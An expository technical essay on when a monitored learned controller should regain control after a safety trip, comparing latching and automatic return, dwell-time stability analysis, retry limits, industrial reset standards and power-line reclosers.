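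A pause can also preserve evidence. Software can log the readings and the command at the moment of the trip, but it can't log what no sensor measures, such as a smear on a lens, a patch of oil on the floor or a part sitting crookedly in the gripper. A technician may find no trace of these once the machine has moved. This is a reason to wait mainly when the machine stops where it tripped. An aircraft keeps flying whichever controller is in charge, and the rover's fallback drives it away from the scene. For these machines, a good recording at the moment of the trip preserves about as much evidence as a pause would.

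The stronger argument is that waiting for a person forces somebody to pay attention. Suppose a controller trips every ten minutes and resumes by itself after three seconds. It trips 144 times a day but is off for only 0.5% of the time, which may not show up in the production figures. If an operator had to restore it each time, somebody would soon ask for a repair. Spacecraft operators accept a pause for similar reasons when a craft enters safe mode and waits for instructions from the ground.

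Still, an operator can follow a rule to press a button without anyone diagnosing the fault, and an operator who has pressed it 143 times today may not examine the next trip closely. A counter that alerts an engineer to repeated trips would draw some of the same attention to the fault while the controller kept working.

### A switch with no way back

Some systems rule out automatic return for a physical reason. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, studied what they call a terminal recovery controller, a fallback that keeps control until the operation ends. On their simulated six-rotor drone, the fallback turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, so the monitor could switch to the fallback but not back.

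The untrusted controller in their test was an ordinary path-following autopilot, which stood in for an off-the-shelf product. The learned part was the monitor. At each step it chose between two actions, to continue or to deploy the parachute, and it had to keep the drone inside a box of permitted airspace around its route. Lazarus and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a score. The score for each step was

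- 0 if the drone stayed inside the box,
- −α if the monitor deployed the parachute,
- −1 if the drone left the box.

The number α sets the penalty for ending the flight early. If the monitor had only one chance to deploy the parachute, and the parachute always kept the drone inside the box, the monitor should deploy it whenever the probability of the drone leaving the box exceeded α. With α at 0.2, it would accept a risk of up to 20%. In practice, the monitor can also wait a step before deciding, so it has to estimate the later consequences of each action.

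It does this with a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future score from taking action a in state s. A deep neural network could represent Q, but then the monitor would be as hard to verify as the controllers it is supposed to watch. Lazarus and colleagues used a weighted sum instead:

Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a).

Here φ is a short list of measurements and θ the list of weights. The simulator tracked more than 250 variables, of which the monitor used nine: the distance to the edge of the box in three directions, the drone's speed in three directions, the wind speed in two, and whether the parachute was already out. After each step, training changed the weights by

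θ ← θ + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] φ(s, a),

where r is the score for the step, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the two actions a′ available there, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The bracket is the difference between what the monitor predicted and what it now has reason to expect. Once trained, the monitor deploys the parachute when Q is higher for deploying than for continuing.

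The one-way switch made training difficult. Reinforcement learning normally includes some random actions so that the program can learn their effects, but here a single random deployment ended the flight. If the monitor acted at random on 1% of steps, and half of those actions were deployments, fewer than 1% of flights lasting 1,000 steps would finish without one. Training therefore included almost no completed missions, and in the first experiments the monitor learned to deploy the parachute on every flight. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by first fitting the weights to flights under a simple hand-written rule, which deployed the parachute whenever the drone came within a set distance of the edge. They then continued training from those weights.

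They tested the result in random winds strong enough to push the unmonitored drone out of the box on about a quarter of flights. They plotted how often each monitor deployed the parachute against how often the drone stayed inside, for several values of α and several distances in the hand-written rule. The learned monitor consistently did better. But the simulated parachute added drag only vertically, so the test is weak evidence of where a real drone would drift.

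A trip is more informative when the failure rate is as high as this one. If a quarter of flights would leave the box, about 46% of the trips from a monitor with Römer and colleagues' rates would be real, compared with 5% if only 2% of runs would fail.

The experiment supports one-way transfer only where the fallback can't be undone. Lazarus and colleagues do not argue that a tripped autopilot is unfit to fly again, and they suggest studying fallbacks that steer the vehicle to safety and then return control. Their score also shows a drawback of any strict latch. When a nuisance trip ends the mission, designers have a reason to set α high, and a high α keeps the monitor from triggering in some cases where it should. A rule that keeps the controller off for hours after every trip could give designers the same reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

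### Reset rules in industry

Industrial safety standards are the most established support for a manual return. Under clause 11.2.7 of IEC 61511, in the edition that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, a safety system that has put the process into a safe state must keep it there until a reset is initiated, unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise. The second edition, from 2016, keeps this rule. The clause doesn't require a person to initiate the reset, so designers have to settle that in the specification, which must cover resetting after a shutdown and any special procedures for restarting.

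The standard also lets operators keep a plant running while they repair a dangerous fault in a safety system that has no spare, provided the plant needs that system only occasionally. They must finish within the repair time that the designers assumed, and other measures must meanwhile reduce the risk by at least as much as the system did when it worked. If the repair takes longer, the plant must go to its safe state.

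For machinery, ISO 13849-1 sets out what a manual reset must be like. PLCnext's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, a guide from a maker of industrial controllers, summarises the conditions:

- The operator uses a separate, hand-operated device and acts deliberately.
- All safety functions and protective equipment are in working order.
- The reset does not itself cause any action or hazard.
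- The operator has a clear view of the working area.

The reset takes effect when the operator releases the button, not when they press it, so a button that is jammed or taped down can't keep resetting the machine. The 2015 edition of the standard, since replaced by the 2023 edition, requires a manual reset only where the risk assessment indicates one.

Nuclear plants follow a stricter rule. Under IEEE 603, the American standard for their safety systems, a protective action that has begun must run to completion, and an operator must deliberately return the safety system to normal. However, the 1991 edition, which US nuclear regulations incorporate, allows an individual measurement channel to clear by itself, so one sensor can exceed its limit and recover without anyone's approval if the plant-level action has not started.

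The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, has the broadest exception. It generally requires someone to deliberately operate a control before a machine can start, restart after a stoppage for any reason, or significantly change its operating conditions. But a machine in automatic mode may restart or change its operating conditions without anyone's intervention if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. Under a separate rule, releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. The regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. The 2006 directive it replaces has nearly the same restart clause.

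### Applying the rules to a learned controller

Most of these rules deal with a machine that has stopped or a safety system that has tripped. They barely address which program controls the plant afterwards. If an operator resets a shutdown valve and restarts the process, the learned controller may resume control only because it was in use before the trip.

Designers can close this gap through the safe state, which IEC 61511 requires them to define for every safety function. They could define it as "the plant is running on its fallback, and the learned controller's commands are blocked" rather than "valve closed". The reset clause would then keep the learned controller off even if the plant never stopped.

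Designing a reset that causes no movement also takes more care than usual. If clearing the latch reconnects the learned controller's output, its current command goes straight to the actuators, and on the rover that command could be full acceleration. To meet the ISO condition, the fallback must stay in control after the reset until someone gives a second, separate command.

Engineers could use the interval between the two commands to test the controller. They could run it with its output disconnected, as in Sha and colleagues' trial run for new programs. However, a flawed network could pass if the situation that caused the trip did not recur. Engineers could test for the flaw more directly by feeding the network the state recorded at the trip and checking whether it repeats the unsafe command. If they have retrained the network, a safe command shows that they have corrected its response to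 that state, though they may not have corrected its response to similar states.

The check that safeguards are working must also cover the controller. An operator can test a light curtain by putting an arm through it, and can see whether anyone is standing in the robot's cell, but nobody can see a flaw in a network's weights. The person restoring the controller would need the trip record, the software version that was running, and someone's judgement about the cause. The reset clauses require none of these. IEC 61511 offers a precedent, because it treats an alarm as part of the safety system whenever the required safety action depends on an operator's response to it. By the same reasoning, the screen that shows the trip record should be independent of the control system that tripped.

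The EU rule on changes in operating conditions could apply even to a machine that never stopped. Switching from a slow fallback to a fast learned controller would plausibly count as a significant change, and would need a deliberate act unless the exception for automatic mode applied. To use the exception, a manufacturer would have to show that an automatic return does not lead to a hazardous situation. Nobody has proved the learned controller itself safe, so the manufacturer would have to rely on the monitor and the fallback, as Phan and colleagues do when they let software return control.

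## The view that control should return automatically

Phan and colleagues can let software return control because of a short proof that a plant that starts in the recoverable region R stays there, whichever controller has authority. When the learned controller has authority, the monitor lets its command through only if the next state will also be in R. When the fallback has authority, the next state will be in R because that is how engineers define R. The plant is therefore still in R one control step later, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that.

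This proof does not depend on the return condition. A system that returned control after a tenth of a second would be as safe as one that never returned it, so a permanent lockout would only make the plant perform worse.

### What a lockout gives up

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework for robots with monitors and fallbacks, and reports how long a drone took to tour four points. The untrusted controller, which came from an open-source autopilot and was not learned, took 10 seconds but could hit obstacles. The fallback alone took 24 seconds. With automatic switching in both directions, the tour took 14 seconds, which avoided 10 of the 14 seconds that a permanent lockout would have added.

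A lockout can also do harm. Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Nothing can remove an excessive dose, so the fallback switches the pump off. This protects the patient from low blood sugar, the danger the monitor checks for. But the patient still needs insulin, and if the pump stayed off until an engineer had looked at the network, blood sugar would rise above its safe range.

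Phan and colleagues add that automatic return makes the fallback easier to design. A fallback that may have to run the plant for days must run it reasonably well, but one that hands back control within seconds can be designed mainly for safety, which makes it simpler and easier to verify.

Lui Sha, who co-wrote the 1995 factory report, has since worked on a design of this kind. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) describes a controller that keeps learning while it operates a robot. The learned controller is in charge within an inner region, which is a scaled-down copy of the safe region. When the state reaches the edge of the inner region, a physics-based fallback takes over until the state is back inside, and then the learned controller resumes. The space between the two regions allows for delays in computing, communication and the actuators.

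### Looking ahead, or keeping a distance

An unlatched design returns control while the plant is still next to the trip boundary, so the learned controller may immediately push the plant back across it. Rapid switching between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering, wears out actuators and gives neither controller time to work.

Phan and colleagues propose two stricter conditions. One uses a simulation of the learned controller and the plant together. Write π(x) for the command that the network would give in state x, and let the simulation start from the current state x₀:

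xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ)).

Control returns if the monitor would not trip at any simulated step, of which there were ten for the pancreas. This condition tests the controller as well as the plant. If the network would still steer toward the same obstacle, the simulation predicts another trip and the fallback keeps control. However, the test covers only the simulated period, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the model f.

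The other condition is that the plant must be further than some distance ε from every state in which the network would cause a trip. (The published formula has a supremum, the largest such distance, where Phan and colleagues must mean the smallest. Taken literally, it would let the network resume at the very edge of the boundary as long as some other dangerous state was far away.)

The rover uses a version of this. At top speed it trips when the simulated clearance falls below 0.41 m. It returns control when every sensor reads at least

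5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 m.

The last three terms add up to the trip distance at top speed. The first term is the distance the rover covers in five control steps at that speed, so even if the network drives straight at the nearest obstacle, it will have control for at least half a second before the next trip.

Requiring a large distance can delay the network's return to control. All 32 sensors must read at least 0.81 m, and a rover centred in a corridor 1.5 m wide has only 0.65 m on each side. The network could drive through that corridor at full speed if it already had control, but after a trip it could not regain control until the fallback had found its way out. In the tests, trips occurred in 456 of 10,000 runs, and in those runs the fallback had control for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds, which is roughly as long as a whole run usually took. Phan and colleagues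 report that the exact choice of distance or simulation length made little difference in their experiments.

### Safe whatever the controller does

Desai and colleagues use a monitor that runs once every Δ seconds. It returns control to the untrusted controller only in states from which the plant would stay safe for 2Δ seconds whatever commands it received. Checking this condition does not involve simulating the controller.

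The factor of two arises because up to Δ seconds can pass after control returns before the monitor runs again, and the fallback may need up to another Δ seconds to act. If the plant is in a state from which nothing can push it out of its safe region within 2Δ seconds, it will stay safe until the fallback acts. Desai and colleagues also require that the fallback always brings the plant into such a state in finite time and holds it there for at least Δ seconds, so that the monitor is sure to detect it. Without this requirement, the system would be safe but might never return control, like the rover in the corridor.

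Suppose the rover used this rule with a check every 0.1 s. From rest, 0.2 s of full acceleration would bring it to 0.32 m/s and move it 0.03 m, and at that speed it needs a clearance of 0.24 m. The network could therefore resume with an obstacle 0.27 m away. At top speed the distance would be 0.57 m. Both are less than the rover's return distance of 0.81 m, so much of that distance is there to prevent chattering and is not needed for safety.

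Phan and colleagues consider the worst-case rule more conservative than simulating the network, because it guards against commands the network would never give. But the rule remains valid if somebody retrains the network or an attacker takes it over, as long as the network's commands stay within the range the designers assumed.

In the drone tests, Desai and colleagues made the return region as large as the rule permits, so that the return condition was the exact opposite of the trip condition. This guarantees the untrusted controller only one monitoring period before the interlock can trip again. Their battery monitor leaves a much wider gap between the two conditions. It lands the drone when the remaining charge might soon be too low for a safe landing, and lets the mission resume only above 85% charge.

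Control engineers call such a gap hysteresis. A thermostat has it too, since it turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used it on a real inverted pendulum under the control of a neural network. They calculated an instability index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can certainly recover it. The monitor trips at 1 and returns control below 0.1. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so the fallback has to remove about two thirds of the deviation before the network resumes. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network let it drift towards a fall, the fallback steadied it, and the network took over again with nobody's approval. (For a rover in the same study they chose differently.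 If an obstacle comes inside the innermost safety zone, the rover stops and an operator must acknowledge the stop.)

Hysteresis also puts a lower limit on the time between switches, as *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves for a general class of systems. The plant can change only so fast, so it needs a minimum time to cross the gap. The rover's gap at top speed is 0.4 m, which takes half a second to cross.

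### Two stable controllers and an unstable plant

A minimum time between switches matters because alternating between two controllers can make the plant swing ever more widely, even if each controller alone would bring it to rest. This is the main technical objection to automatic return, and Kloos and Majumdar's *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades* gives an example small enough to work through by hand.

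The state has two components, x₁ and x₂, and the target is zero for both. With the controller included, the plant follows ẋ = Ax, where A is one of two matrices (a semicolon starts a new row):

A_old = [−0.01, 1; −1, −0.01]

A_new = [−0.01, 2; −0.5, −0.01].

Under the old controller, the state spirals slowly inwards along near-circles. Under the new one, it spirals inwards along near-ellipses that are twice as wide as they are high. If the state starts at the top of an ellipse, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a quarter turn under the new controller takes it to the wide end, at x₁ = 2. If the old controller takes over there, the state follows a circle of radius 2 and reaches x₂ = −2 a quarter turn later. Its distance from the target has doubled in half a turn, or grown by a factor of 1.94 after allowing for the slight inward drift. If the new controller then takes over again, the distance can grow in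 the same way.

That timing was chosen to be unlucky, but Kloos and Majumdar show that a plausible supervisor can do something similar. Their safety rule gives control to the old controller whenever the state is about to cross one half of the horizontal axis, and the supervisor returns control to the new controller as soon as the rule permits. The new controller was in use 75.4% of the time. The system obeyed the safety rule throughout, but in the simulation its swings grew into the hundreds, while either controller alone kept them within about ten.

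To find out how long the supervisor must wait, engineers use Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function measures how far the state is from the target in such a way that the measure always falls while a given controller is running. Here the two functions are

V_old = x₁² + x₂² and V_new = x₁² + 4x₂².

V_old and V_new each fall at a rate of 0.02 per unit of time under their own controllers. A switch changes which measure applies, and since V_new can be up to four times V_old, it can undo a lot of progress. Part of that factor comes only from the choice of units. Halving V_new leaves its rate of decline unchanged and keeps it between half and twice V_old. The largest jump at a switch is then a factor μ of 2.

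If the system stays with each controller for a time τ, the measure shrinks by a factor of e^(0.02τ) between switches and grows by at most 2 at each one. The shrinking wins if

τ > ln 2 / 0.02 = 50 ln 2 ≈ 34.7.

Without the halving, the same calculation would give 69.3, so a clumsy choice of functions can double the wait.

The theorem that Kloos and Majumdar use requires this dwell time only on average. The number of switches in any period of length t must be at most N₀ + t/τ, where N₀ is a constant that *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013) calls the chatter bound. A larger N₀ permits a few quick switches if longer stays make up for them. The supervisor has to trip whenever safety requires it, so it can adjust only how long the old controller stays in control afterwards. It counts control steps and waits until the average is long enough.

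In the example, this wait severely limits use of the new controller. The supervisor acts every π/4 time units, so the average dwell time is 45 steps. Each trip involves two switches, one to the old controller and one back, so a full cycle must last 90 steps on average. The safety rule forces a trip after at most seven steps of the new controller. No supervisor with this dwell time could therefore use the new controller for more than 7/90, or about 7.8%, of the time. (Kloos and Majumdar print the limit as 0.07.) Their waiting rule achieved 6.3%.

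A supervisor that uses the preferred controller only 6.3% of the time is little better than a lockout. But that example has extremely weak damping, and the same method did much better on a simulated bicycle. Kloos and Majumdar used a dwell time of 27 milliseconds for the bicycle. (The constants they print would give about 54, which is still short compared with the 200 milliseconds or more between disturbances.) The supervisor used the preferred controller 71% to 82% of the time, which was over 99% of the time that safety allowed. The method's success depends on how long the plant takes to settle compared with how often something disturbs it.

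The instability also depends on the safety rule setting no limit on how large the state could become. Suppose engineers had required the state to stay within 10 units of the target. The old controller never increases that distance, so the disc of radius 10 is a recoverable region for it, and a sound monitor would trip before the state left the disc. The plant could still swing back and forth near its limits indefinitely, which would be bad for the machinery and its output, but the state could not grow without bound. When applied to Phan and colleagues' proof, the objection therefore shows only that a poor return condition can ruin performance, not that it can break the safety limits.

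### Waiting a fixed time

Many designs simply build in a wait. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), the fallback keeps control for a calculated dwell time and then hands it back. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) adds a filter that blocks any switch until the current controller has run for at least τ steps, where

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

In formulas of this type, κ limits how much a controller can amplify a disturbance at first, and ρ is the factor by which the disturbance then shrinks at each step. With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.9, the wait is 14 steps.

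*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* describes a delivery robot whose learned controller had to wait a cautious, fixed time before regaining control. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. To set the wait, the researchers simulated the fallback controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each, almost 1.2 million runs, and recorded how long the robot took to settle within 0.1 m of the path. The slowest recovery from any state in the recoverable region took 12.45 seconds, so the learned controller had to wait that long after every switch to the fallback, even when the robot had recovered sooner.

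On a track with right-angled corners, the fully trained network alone averaged 0.730 m/s but strayed up to 1.375 m from the path. The fallback alone averaged 0.490 m/s and strayed at most 0.539 m. The combined system stayed within 0.708 m but averaged only 0.492 m/s, so automatic return gained almost no speed over the fallback. At that speed the robot covers about 6 m during the wait before control returns, and the straight sections were only 7.5 to 10 m long, so after a trip at one corner the network would have had little time in control before the next corner. On a gently curving track, the network rarely tripped the interlock, and the combined system was as fast as the network alone.

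The researchers attribute part of the loss to the long wait and suggest using an average dwell time instead. That would need a new calculation, because a system that is stable if every stay lasts at least a certain time may not be stable if the stays only average that time. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample.

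Waiting has a more basic limitation for learned controllers, because all the dwell-time calculations above assume that each controller is stable on its own. Kloos and Majumdar make this assumption explicitly, and it is reasonable for a new controller that engineers have already tested under normal conditions, but nobody has proved it for a typical neural network. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) points out that when one of the systems is unstable, slow switching alone cannot guarantee stability, and designers must also limit how long the unstable system is in use.

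A small extension of the earlier arithmetic shows why. Suppose the measure grows at a rate g while the learned controller runs for a time T₁, and falls at a rate λ while the fallback runs for a time T₀. A full cycle includes two switches, so the measure shrinks over the cycle only if

λT₀ > gT₁ + 2 ln μ.

The longer an unstable controller runs, the longer the fallback must run afterwards, and the designers can't calculate how long without a value for g. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) addresses this problem for linear plants whose equations are unknown. The fallback runs until there is enough data to certify that the learned controller is stabilising, and the data also determine the minimum dwell time. The method does not extend directly to a neural network driving a robot through a street.

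### Returning without a wait

Some of the same researchers later dropped the fixed wait. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, return control as soon as the robot is close enough to its path and pointing in nearly the right direction. They describe the robot's error by a vector x, made up of its sideways distance from the path and its heading error, and calculate in advance an ellipse xᵀPx ≤ c inside which the fallback reliably brings the robot back to the path. Control returns when

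xᵀPx ≤ αc,

where α, the hysteresis ratio, is a number between 0 and 1. The system can also change from one version of the fallback to a faster one during a recovery.

In simulations that used the same equations as the design, the combined fallbacks took 2.5 seconds on average to recover and never more than 4.4. The earlier study used a different robot with different settings, but its 12.45-second wait was still much longer.

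Jäger and colleagues say that no dwell time is necessary because P supplies a common Lyapunov function, which would make the system stable under any pattern of switching inside the ellipse. A common Lyapunov function has to decrease under every controller in the switching scheme. Jäger and colleagues checked this only for the fallback, over the range of path curvatures that the robot might meet. They could hardly have checked it for the learned controller, since the design treats that controller as unverified.

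Kloos and Majumdar's example shows that the difference matters. Their V_old falls steadily under the old controller, so it would pass the test that Jäger and colleagues applied. But V_old quadruples when the new controller moves the state from the top of the ellipse to the wide end, and the system that alternates between the two controllers is unstable. The stability claim therefore covers the fallback on a path whose curvature changes, but not handing control back to a neural network. When control goes back to the network, the design depends on the monitor tripping in time.

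The experiments support this. Jäger and colleagues made the untrusted controller turn the wrong way at intervals and varied how far ahead the monitor looked before allowing a command. The table gives the largest distance from a circular path in any configuration; the limit was 1 m.

| Monitor looks ahead | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
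| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

With idealised equations, looking one step ahead kept the robot within its limit in all 4,000 runs. The realistic simulation added wheel slip and sensor noise, so the monitor had to trip much earlier. On the real robot, only the 15-step setting was safe in every configuration.

By contrast, the deviations showed no trend when Jäger and colleagues varied the return condition, setting α to 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in the realistic simulation. This fits Phan and colleagues' claim that safety depends on the trip and not on the return, but it is a weak test. Because xᵀPx grows with the square of the error, an α of 0.8 moves the return boundary inwards by only about 11%, whereas the pendulum's threshold of 0.1 moves it by 68%.

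Finally, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver drove the robot along an urban test track, with the monitor looking 12 steps ahead. Over three runs, the fallback took over about once per run, never for more than 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. Three runs are too few to assess rare failures, but they show that returning control automatically can have little downside when the network is mostly competent.

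### When the return condition does affect safety

Phan and colleagues' proof depends on sound sensors, a correct model and a working fallback that acts in time. They assume full knowledge of the state and leave differences between the model and the real plant to future work. Desai and colleagues also assume accurate state estimates, and their drone flew among fixed, known obstacles with no wind.

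Suppose a loose connection makes the rover's forward sensor read 2 m, its maximum, most of the time. The sensor works for a moment, detects a narrow post that no other sensor can detect, and trips the interlock. The rover stops 0.2 m from the post, and the reading jumps back to 2 m. The return condition now holds, so the network resumes control, and the monitor cannot prevent a collision because it uses the same reading. Keeping the network switched off would not help much, since the fallback chooses its heading from the same sensors. The rover should therefore stay stopped until someone repairs the connection, whichever controller would otherwise be driving.

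A wrong model is a more direct problem for automatic return. In one configuration of the real-robot tests, with the monitor looking five steps ahead, the fallback stepped in six times and the robot broke its 1 m limit all six times. The switching rule still allowed control to return after each violation, because it depended only on the robot's current position. Under the proof's assumptions, which include a correct model, the robot can never leave its limits, so the first violation showed that the model or another assumption was wrong. A rule that kept the learned controller off after any such violation could have prevented the later ones, except any that the fallback would have caused by itself.

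Some errors are harder to notice. According to the analysis in the earlier path-tracking study, the robot would stay within 0.681 m of its path while recovering. With a deliberately undertrained network, it strayed 0.936 m because the track had sharper turns than the analysis had covered. An alarm set at the 1 m limit would not have sounded, even though most of the safety margin was gone.

The fallback can fail too. Desai and colleagues ran their drone software in simulation for 104 hours. The untrusted components were in control more than 96% of the time, and on 109 occasions a fallback took over and averted a possible failure. The drone also crashed 34 times, each time because the computer did not run the fallback soon enough after the monitor signalled the switch. If those 34 cases are additional to the 109, the fallback failed almost one time in four when the drone needed it. Phan and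 colleagues argue as if that chance were zero. If it is one in four, how often the system returns control matters a great deal, because each return can lead to another switch to the fallback.

Desai and colleagues expect that an operating system designed for strict timing would prevent these crashes. Nesti and colleagues run their pendulum controller's fallback and monitor on such a system, isolated from the network's software, and the monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time. This design makes the proof's assumptions more likely to hold, but a designer still has to decide what the system should do if they don't.

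Part of the answer can be automatic. Before returning control, the system can compare predicted and actual stopping distances, which would reveal the rover's worn brakes, and keep the learned controller off if the two differ by more than the design allowed for. Mao and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to assume the fallback is safe when its model may be badly wrong, for example in freezing rain, so they update that model while the robot is running.

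Such a comparison would detect weak brakes or a slippery floor. It could miss the loose sensor, because a reading stuck at 2 m can match a prediction that there is nothing ahead. It would also have missed the cause of the drone crashes in any flight where the fallback started just in time. To detect that cause, the software would have to record the delay between each trip and the fallback's first command, and not return control when the delay came close to the limit.

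## Views in between: limited retries and staged return

Automatic checks on braking distance or fallback delay can keep a learned controller off when something measurable has gone wrong. Other faults show up only as repeated trips of the interlock. Some designs therefore let the controller resume by itself at first, but call a person if it trips the interlock again too soon.

### Retries with a limit

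Engineers would draw such a design as a state machine, a diagram of the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. If the design allows N automatic returns within a time window W, it needs three states:

- **Learned.** The learned controller has authority. If it trips, the system moves to Fallback, or to Locked out if it has already made N automatic returns within the last W.
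- **Fallback.** The fallback has authority. When the return condition holds, the system goes back to Learned and records an automatic return.
- **Locked out.** The fallback keeps authority until a confirmer approves the return, which also clears the record.

Allowing no retries gives the strict manual rule, and removing the limit gives fully automatic return. With one retry an hour, a rover that trips at 10:00 resumes by itself, and a second trip at 10:40 locks the network out. If the second trip comes at 11:10, the network gets another retry. A fault that causes a trip every 61 minutes would therefore stop the rover 23 times a day without ever causing a lockout. A second limit over a longer window, such as three returns a day, would lock the network out at the fourth trip.

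Before choosing N, designers also have to decide how long the fallback stays in control. *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (2022) simulates a controller that has learned a destabilising rule from noisy data and keeps learning. When the fallback returned control as soon as the plant was back under the trip threshold, the system switched rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. When the fallback stayed on for 30 steps, one switch was enough. A counter would have recorded many trips in the first case and one in the second, even though the initial flaw was the same.

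Like a retry limit, an average dwell time requirement allows a few quick switches. When switches come too fast, it only makes the controller wait longer, whereas a retry limit eventually brings in a person, on the assumption that repeated trips indicate a fault.

### How much a repeated trip reveals

As an invented example, suppose that 10% of trips come from a persistent fault, such as a flaw in the network or a failing sensor, and the rest from passing disturbances. After an automatic return, the probability of another trip within an hour is 0.9 if the cause was a persistent fault and 0.05 if it was a passing disturbance.

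Before the second trip, the odds of a persistent fault are 1 to 9. The second trip multiplies them by 0.9/0.05 = 18:

1/9 × 18 = 2.

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of about 67%, up from 10%. A third trip within an hour of the next return would multiply the odds by 18 again, to 36 to 1, or 97%. If instead the first hour passes without a trip, the probability falls from 10% to about 1.2%, which is a reason to stop counting old trips.

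The table follows 1,000 first trips, assuming that the same probabilities apply after every return.

| Retries allowed | Lockouts | Needless lockouts | Extra trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| 1 | 135 | 45 | 135 |
| 2 | 83 | 2 | 218 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 291 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 947 |

The first retry avoids 855 needless lockouts but lets persistent faults cause 90 more trips. The second avoids only 43 more lockouts and allows another 81 such trips. A third gains almost nothing. One retry is clearly worthwhile here unless a repeated trip is very dangerous, but further retries are hard to defend.

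The right number of retries depends on how common persistent faults are. If they caused only 1% of first trips, a second trip would raise the probability of a persistent fault to 15%, and a third would raise it to 77%. Two retries might then be reasonable.

### Power-line reclosers

Electricity companies have used limited retries for decades. When lightning strikes an overhead line, it can start an arc that short-circuits the line. A circuit breaker disconnects the line, the arc goes out, and usually there is nothing to repair. Most electrical faults are temporary, according to GE Grid Solutions, so reconnecting automatically generally works. If a broken part is still causing a short circuit, the breaker trips again, and after a few attempts it locks out.

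*Field Experience with Enhanced Hybrid Single Phase Tripping and Reclosing*, by Henville, Zhang and Nagpal, reports results from six 500 kV lines belonging to the Canadian utility BC Hydro. Over two summer lightning seasons the lines tripped 25 times, 23 of them because of real faults. Automatic reclosing was on for 22 of those faults and restored the line after 21 of them, or 95%. This is a small sample from lines where lightning is common, so the rate elsewhere may be lower.

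On these lines, the relay also checks whether the arc is out before reconnecting. A power line has three conductors, and after a fault on one, the breaker opens only that one. The other two can keep feeding the arc through the electric field between them. While the arc burns, it keeps the voltage on the open conductor low. Once the arc is out, that voltage rises to around 50 kV and its timing lines up with the voltages on the other two. The relay checks for both signs. If they do not appear in time, it opens all three conductors to cut off the arc's supply, then reconnects the line. Henville and colleagues say that without this check, staff would probably have had to reconnect the line by hand after four of the trips.

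Power companies disagree about how often to retry reconnecting a line. *Reclosure Jurisdictional Review Best Practice* (2022), from the Electrical Safety Authority in Ontario, Canada, asked 11 organisations whether they try again about a minute after a failed attempt. Three said yes, one said no, and seven said it varied. In the *Reclosing Practices Survey Report* (2024), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, one respondent described reconnecting certain lines only once, after five seconds.

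Reconnecting after a fixed wait can fail badly in unusual conditions. During the blackout of 14 August 2003, two lines in Michigan reconnected half a second after they had tripped, with no check of grid conditions at either end. In *Advantages and Disadvantages of EHV Automatic Reclosing* (2009), NERC, North America's grid reliability organisation, reports that the two halves of the state were falling out of step during that half-second. By the time the lines reconnected, the angle between the voltages at the ends of one line had grown from about 15 degrees before the trip to 80, and on the other line it had reached 120. Both lines tripped again at once. Simulations suggest that the area would have blacked out anyway, but reconnecting at such angles can damage generators and destroy circuit breakers.

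NERC recommends considering a voltage check before reconnecting lines exposed to this danger. It describes a relay that measures the voltage across the open breaker in 20 to 50 milliseconds. If the voltage is too high, the system should skip the attempt, because waiting for a better reading could mean reconnecting at an unpredictable moment. Retries also helped that day, when automatic reclosing restored power to the area around Toledo, Ohio, after several failed attempts.

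A recloser follows fixed rules and doesn't learn, but its retry logic also applies to a learned controller that has been tripped. Like the line, the controller has been disconnected and may or may not still be faulty. BC Hydro's practice of testing whether the cause has gone applies too. The success rate does not, because utilities have long records of how often line faults persist, and the designers of a new learned controller have nothing comparable. They have to start with a guess for their equivalent of the 10% in the example.

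### When trips come in clusters

The calculation assumed that one passing disturbance does not make another more likely. The assumption fails during lightning storms. BC Hydro's lines run in parallel pairs, and a storm can cause faults on both lines of a pair within minutes.

Suppose low sun dazzles the rover's sensors all afternoon, so that half of all passing disturbances lead to another trip within the hour. A second trip now multiplies the odds of a persistent fault by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which raises its probability from 10% to about 17%. A third trip raises it to 26%. If designers set the limit using data from cloudy days, it will lock the network out on sunny afternoons when nothing is wrong with it.

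A warehouse with 20 rovers could compare when they trip. If most of them trip within the same few minutes, the sun is a likely explanation. But the rovers probably run the same network, so a flawed update could also make them all trip together. A rule that ignored simultaneous trips would also miss that flaw.

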